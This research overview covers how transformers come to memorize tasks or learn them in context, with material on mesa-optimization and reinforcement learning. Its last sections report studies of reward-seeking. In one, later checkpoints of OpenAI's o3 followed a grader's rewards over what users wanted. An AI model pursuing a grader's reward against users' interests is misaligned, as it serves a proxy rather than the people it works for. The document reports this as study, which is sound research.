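$$\hat{w}_{\text{recall}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

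Here *x* and *y* are the inputs and targets of the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If a task can have any weights, drawn from a normal distribution, the best method is ridge regression, which works from the examples alone:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

For example, suppose each task has a single weight, which is 1 or −1 in the training tasks and 0.5 in a new task. After ten examples with an input of 1 and a target of 0.5, and with the experiment's noise variance of 0.25, recall gives an estimate of 1.00 and ridge regression gives 0.49. More examples bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5 but leave the recall estimate at 1.00.

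The main network had eight layers. After training on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like recall, with excellent predictions on those tasks and poor ones on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more examples of the same tasks. This strengthened recall up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, contrary to what one would expect, the extra examples made the network behave more like ridge regression and improved its predictions on new tasks.

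Recall has a lower error on the training tasks than ridge regression, so a network that settles on ridge regression scores slightly worse in training than it could. Strictly, the selection pressure still favoured recall. Greater diversity shrank recall's advantage, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that some built-in tendency of transformer training then led the networks to ridge regression.

The formula by Wurgaft and colleagues in the previous section describes such a preference for the simpler method. It also implies that the network should end up memorizing. Raventós and colleagues had looked for such a late switch in a smaller network. With few tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards recall. The turning point came later with more tasks, in proportion to *M*<sup>0.47</sup>, so four times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of about 1.9. With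 more than 1,024 tasks, the network did not turn back within 2 million steps, although it should have under the same rule. Either there is a real boundary, or the delay grows much faster near the threshold, a possibility that no finite training run can rule out.

The team tested whether the network was failing to keep thousands of tasks apart. They built a version of recall that blurred each stored task by whatever amount worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still outperformed it. The transformer's predictions therefore did not come from a blurred memory, although limited capacity could still have led training towards ridge regression.

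### More capacity, more memorizing

The smaller network had four layers, each half as wide, and its threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When the number of tasks is fixed at 8,192, between the two networks' thresholds, further training moves the smaller network towards ridge regression and the larger one towards recall. In this range, added capacity hinders in-context learning of new tasks.

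The larger network has about eight times as many weights as the small one, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the large network wider had no effect, so the threshold does not keep rising in proportion to the number of weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits what a network can store, lowered the threshold but also made the network's predictions less accurate.

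In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) obtained what looks like the opposite result, because their networks needed to be large. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by mixing the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. A scrambled 3 might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in another, so a network can learn a new task's labels only from examples. They trained a separate network for each combination of network size and number of tasks.

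They also trained ordinary classifiers that saw one image at a time and so could not learn from examples. The number of tasks these could fit rose in proportion to their size, as expected if each task takes up storage. Above a certain size and number of training tasks, transformers were not limited in this way and could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including ones they had not trained on. This took at least 8,192 training tasks. Transformers that were too small or trained on too few tasks failed on new ones.

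The maze example in the previous section suggests how both results can be true. Even the smaller network in the regression experiment had enough capacity for ridge regression, so adding more mainly helped with storing tasks. The smallest image networks probably had too little capacity for any general method.

Kirsch and colleagues found an intermediate phase between memorizing and learning, in which the network used the examples to identify which of its training tasks it had been given. Its accuracy rose with each example, but only on those tasks. A language model that improves with examples may therefore be recognizing a familiar task rather than learning a new one.

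### Parameters and working memory

Above the threshold, the learned method was fairly general. The table gives accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. The transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, had trained only on tasks made from digits. The last column shows results for ordinary gradient descent, which learned each task from scratch. Guessing would score about 10 percent.

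| Test images | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Kirsch and colleagues trace the LSTM's poor results to its working memory. An LSTM has to pass everything it has learned from the examples through one list of numbers of fixed length. A transformer keeps a record of every example at every layer, so its memory is roughly

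$$\text{memory} \propto \text{width} \times \text{layers} \times \text{length of input}$$

A transformer with four layers and a width of 250 has a working memory of about 100,000 numbers after reading 100 examples. A recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) with a list of 1,000 numbers has a working memory of 1,000 numbers, however many examples it has read. It also has millions of parameters, because the number of connections between those numbers grows with the square of the list's length. A network's parameter count can therefore be very different from the size of its working memory.

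When the team compared several designs at various memory sizes, those with the same amount of memory learned about equally well, despite very different parameter counts. Memory predicted in-context learning better than the number of parameters did, but the number of tasks the ordinary classifiers could store depended on their size. "Capacity" therefore covers at least two things, the parameters that let a network memorize and the working memory that lets it learn from examples. Adding a layer to a transformer increases both, so the separation is imperfect.

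### When variety slows learning

More varied tasks do not always help. With many tasks, the image networks gained little from memorizing any one of them, and the training loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps before dropping sharply. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau. In runs of 50,000 steps, networks trained on the most tasks often never left it unless each training step averaged over a large batch of tasks. The tasks favoured a general method and the network had room for one, but training had not reached it, which illustrates the reachability condition of Hubinger and colleagues.

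Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by making the data less even, using the same shuffling of the labels in part of each batch. The network first memorized that shuffling and then learned the general method.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) had also found that the arrangement of the data matters. Raventós and colleagues report that in-context learning in Chan's toy setting needed data with two properties, rare classes and burstiness. A bursty item appears several times close together and then not for a long while, like a surname in a news article. A network seldom benefits from memorizing a rare item, but it benefits from reading the item's meaning from a nearby example every time the item recurs. Ordinary text has both properties, which may be one reason that language models learn in context even though no one designed tasks to teach them to.

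### One step of gradient descent

Matching ridge regression does not show how a network gets its answer. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed that it runs gradient descent on the examples. Suppose the estimate of the weights starts at zero and takes one step of size η downhill on the squared error. The prediction for a new input is then

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = \eta \sum_j y_j\,(x_j \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

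Each earlier target counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, does the same, at least in a simplified version called linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues set the weights of one linear attention layer by hand so that it carried out this step, and reported many experiments in which trained transformers behaved much like gradient descent.

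Whether training finds these weights depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* studies a one-layer network that learns to continue sequences. Each sequence has its own rule *W*, which turns each item into the next. The first item is a list of numbers. If every product in which one of those numbers appears exactly once averages zero over the training data, training converges to the gradient descent step that von Oswald and colleagues had built by hand. Otherwise, it generally converges to something else. Independent numbers with a mean of zero meet the condition, as long as they are not prone to extreme values. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data, though the proof relies on a special starting point for training.

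Even when the condition is satisfied, the network may perform badly. If the first item comes from a standard normal distribution, the network learns to take a gradient step but still does not recover the rule, probably because training fixes the step size, which then suits some sequences and not others. Suppose the true weight is 2 and the step size is 0.2. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the targets are 2 and 4, and one step gives 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, which is exactly right. If both inputs are 1, one step gives only 0.2 × (2 + 2) = 0.8.

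### How depth grows with the range of tasks

A deeper network can take more steps. If *s* is the sum of the squared inputs, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η*s*. In the second case above, *s* is 2 and the factor is 0.6, so ten steps bring the estimate to 1.99. With the same step size η and an *s* of 20, the factor is −3 and every step triples the error. The step size has to be small enough for the largest *s* the network will be given, so the error shrinks slowly when *s* is small.

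*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about this difficulty for regression with several weights. It measures task diversity by κ, the ratio between the largest and the smallest spread of the inputs in any direction, rather than by the number of tasks. A million problems with the same spread would have a κ of 1. If each layer may only correct the predictions and must leave the inputs unchanged, the network needs about √κ layers. Without that restriction, it needs about log κ. With fewer layers, whatever the weights, the restricted network's answer to some problem is wrong by at least half the true value, and the unrestricted network also makes an error that does not shrink.

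| Range of inputs κ | √κ | ln κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.2 |

The figures leave out constant factors, so they show only how the required depth grows with diversity. A hundredfold increase in diversity multiplies the required depth by ten in one case and doubles it in the other. A known numerical method reaches each limit. One varies its step size on a planned schedule, and the other, Newton's method, accounts for the inputs' spread in every direction. Depth is therefore an enabling condition, and the amount needed depends on the tasks.

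Gatmiry and colleagues also separate depth from the number of parameters. A looped transformer runs the same layer repeatedly, so 20 passes use no more parameters than one, and it can match the log κ limit. It is also more reliable than a network with different weights in every layer. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail badly when the data change slightly, and the change needed to cause this shrinks exponentially with depth. Looped networks avoid this if their training includes enough problems with widely spread inputs. More parameters at the same depth can therefore be a disadvantage, as they were in the regression experiment, but here the network overfits the distribution of problems instead of storing individual tasks. These theorems concern what the best weights can do, and training may not find them.

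### Whether language models optimize in context

In regression, the two main theories of in-context learning are each right for a different range of training task counts. Below a threshold number of tasks, the network matches its examples to stored tasks, and above it, the network fits new tasks. Language models train on text, where nobody knows how to count the tasks, so it is hard to say which side of the threshold they are on.

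Some evidence favours recognition. Gatmiry and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that language models can infer which task they are doing even from examples with random labels. A network that fitted a rule to those labels would learn a meaningless rule. But larger models more often follow examples that contradict what they have memorized, as described in the previous section, which suggests that they do learn something from the labels. A large model probably both recognizes tasks and learns from the labels to some extent.

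The dispute is also partly about words. One rival account holds that in-context learning is kernel regression, which predicts a target by averaging the targets of similar examples. The formula for one gradient step is close to that description, so both names can fit the same computation. A layer that does this computation calculates a weighted sum without comparing candidate answers, which a learned optimizer does under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A deep or looped network that repeatedly corrects an estimate fits that definition better, but the evidence for such networks comes from regression, not language.

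### Selection during reinforcement learning

Researchers have more recently studied similar questions in reinforcement learning, where learned objectives are a greater worry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained basic recurrent networks to forage, and the networks planned ahead and remembered food patches by several of their features. This is close to Milton's idea that scattered but predictable food favours memory and planning, although the experimenters had given the networks their capacity in advance.

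Two networks of equal size trained on equal tasks could still differ just because one trained for longer. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that, during training, networks move from simple policies that receive much less reward than they could to complex ones that receive nearly the maximum. In a small grid world, performance improved in sudden jumps, and a measure of the policy's complexity rose with it.

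*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures selection directly in a language model, using an equation that George Price devised for evolution:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

In biology, *z* is a trait and *w* is an individual's number of offspring. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the change in the trait between parent and offspring. In the language model, the traits were patterns of internal activity, and reward on school mathematics problems replaced number of offspring. The researchers measured the patterns at layer 12 and trained only later layers. A given text therefore always produced the same pattern, which removed the second term, so the average could change only if the model wrote different text.

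Each pattern changed in the direction of its initial correlation with reward, though the size and path of the change varied. The published example tracks only three patterns, which levelled off while the model's accuracy was still rising.

Selection also requires variants that already exist. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can direct different problems to different strategies that were already in the pretraining data, and that this sometimes contributes more to the gains than improving the strategies does. If this holds for search, reinforcement learning on varied tasks may lead a model to use a search procedure it learned from text more widely, rather than create a new one. The variety of the pretraining data would then matter as much as the variety of the later tasks.

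The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied environments favour reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what the grader rewards. The boundary between local skills and reward-seeking is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start multiplies the number of environments it needs by a roughly constant factor. The framework from Apollo Research and its collaborators could help test such arguments because it quantifies the training pressures involved.

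Few tests have been done on real models, and their results disagree. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded something different from what its users wanted. Later versions followed the grader more often. A blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both tests compared different amounts of training, not different numbers of training environments, so neither checks the prediction about variety.

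### Capacity and tasks combined

The table combines low and high capacity with narrow and diverse tasks. For in-context learning, "high capacity" is relative, since the larger network in the regression experiment is tiny compared with a language model.

| | Narrow tasks | Diverse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity** | In-context learning: recalls training tasks (experiment). Planning: little or none (inference). | In-context learning: solves new tasks if a general method fits, otherwise fails on them (experiment). Planning: appears in basic foraging networks (experiment). |
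| **High capacity** | In-context learning: recalls training tasks, and does so up to a higher number of them (experiment). Planning: little, because stored answers suffice (inference). | In-context learning: solves new tasks, unless training stalls (experiment). Planning: signs of it in larger language models (observation, without separate control of size and data). |

Experiments on in-context learning have covered all four combinations of low or high capacity with narrow or broad tasks, and networks with high capacity and narrow tasks did not learn a general method. For planning, however, the conclusion about narrow tasks rests on the argument that a network doesn't need to search when it can store the answers.
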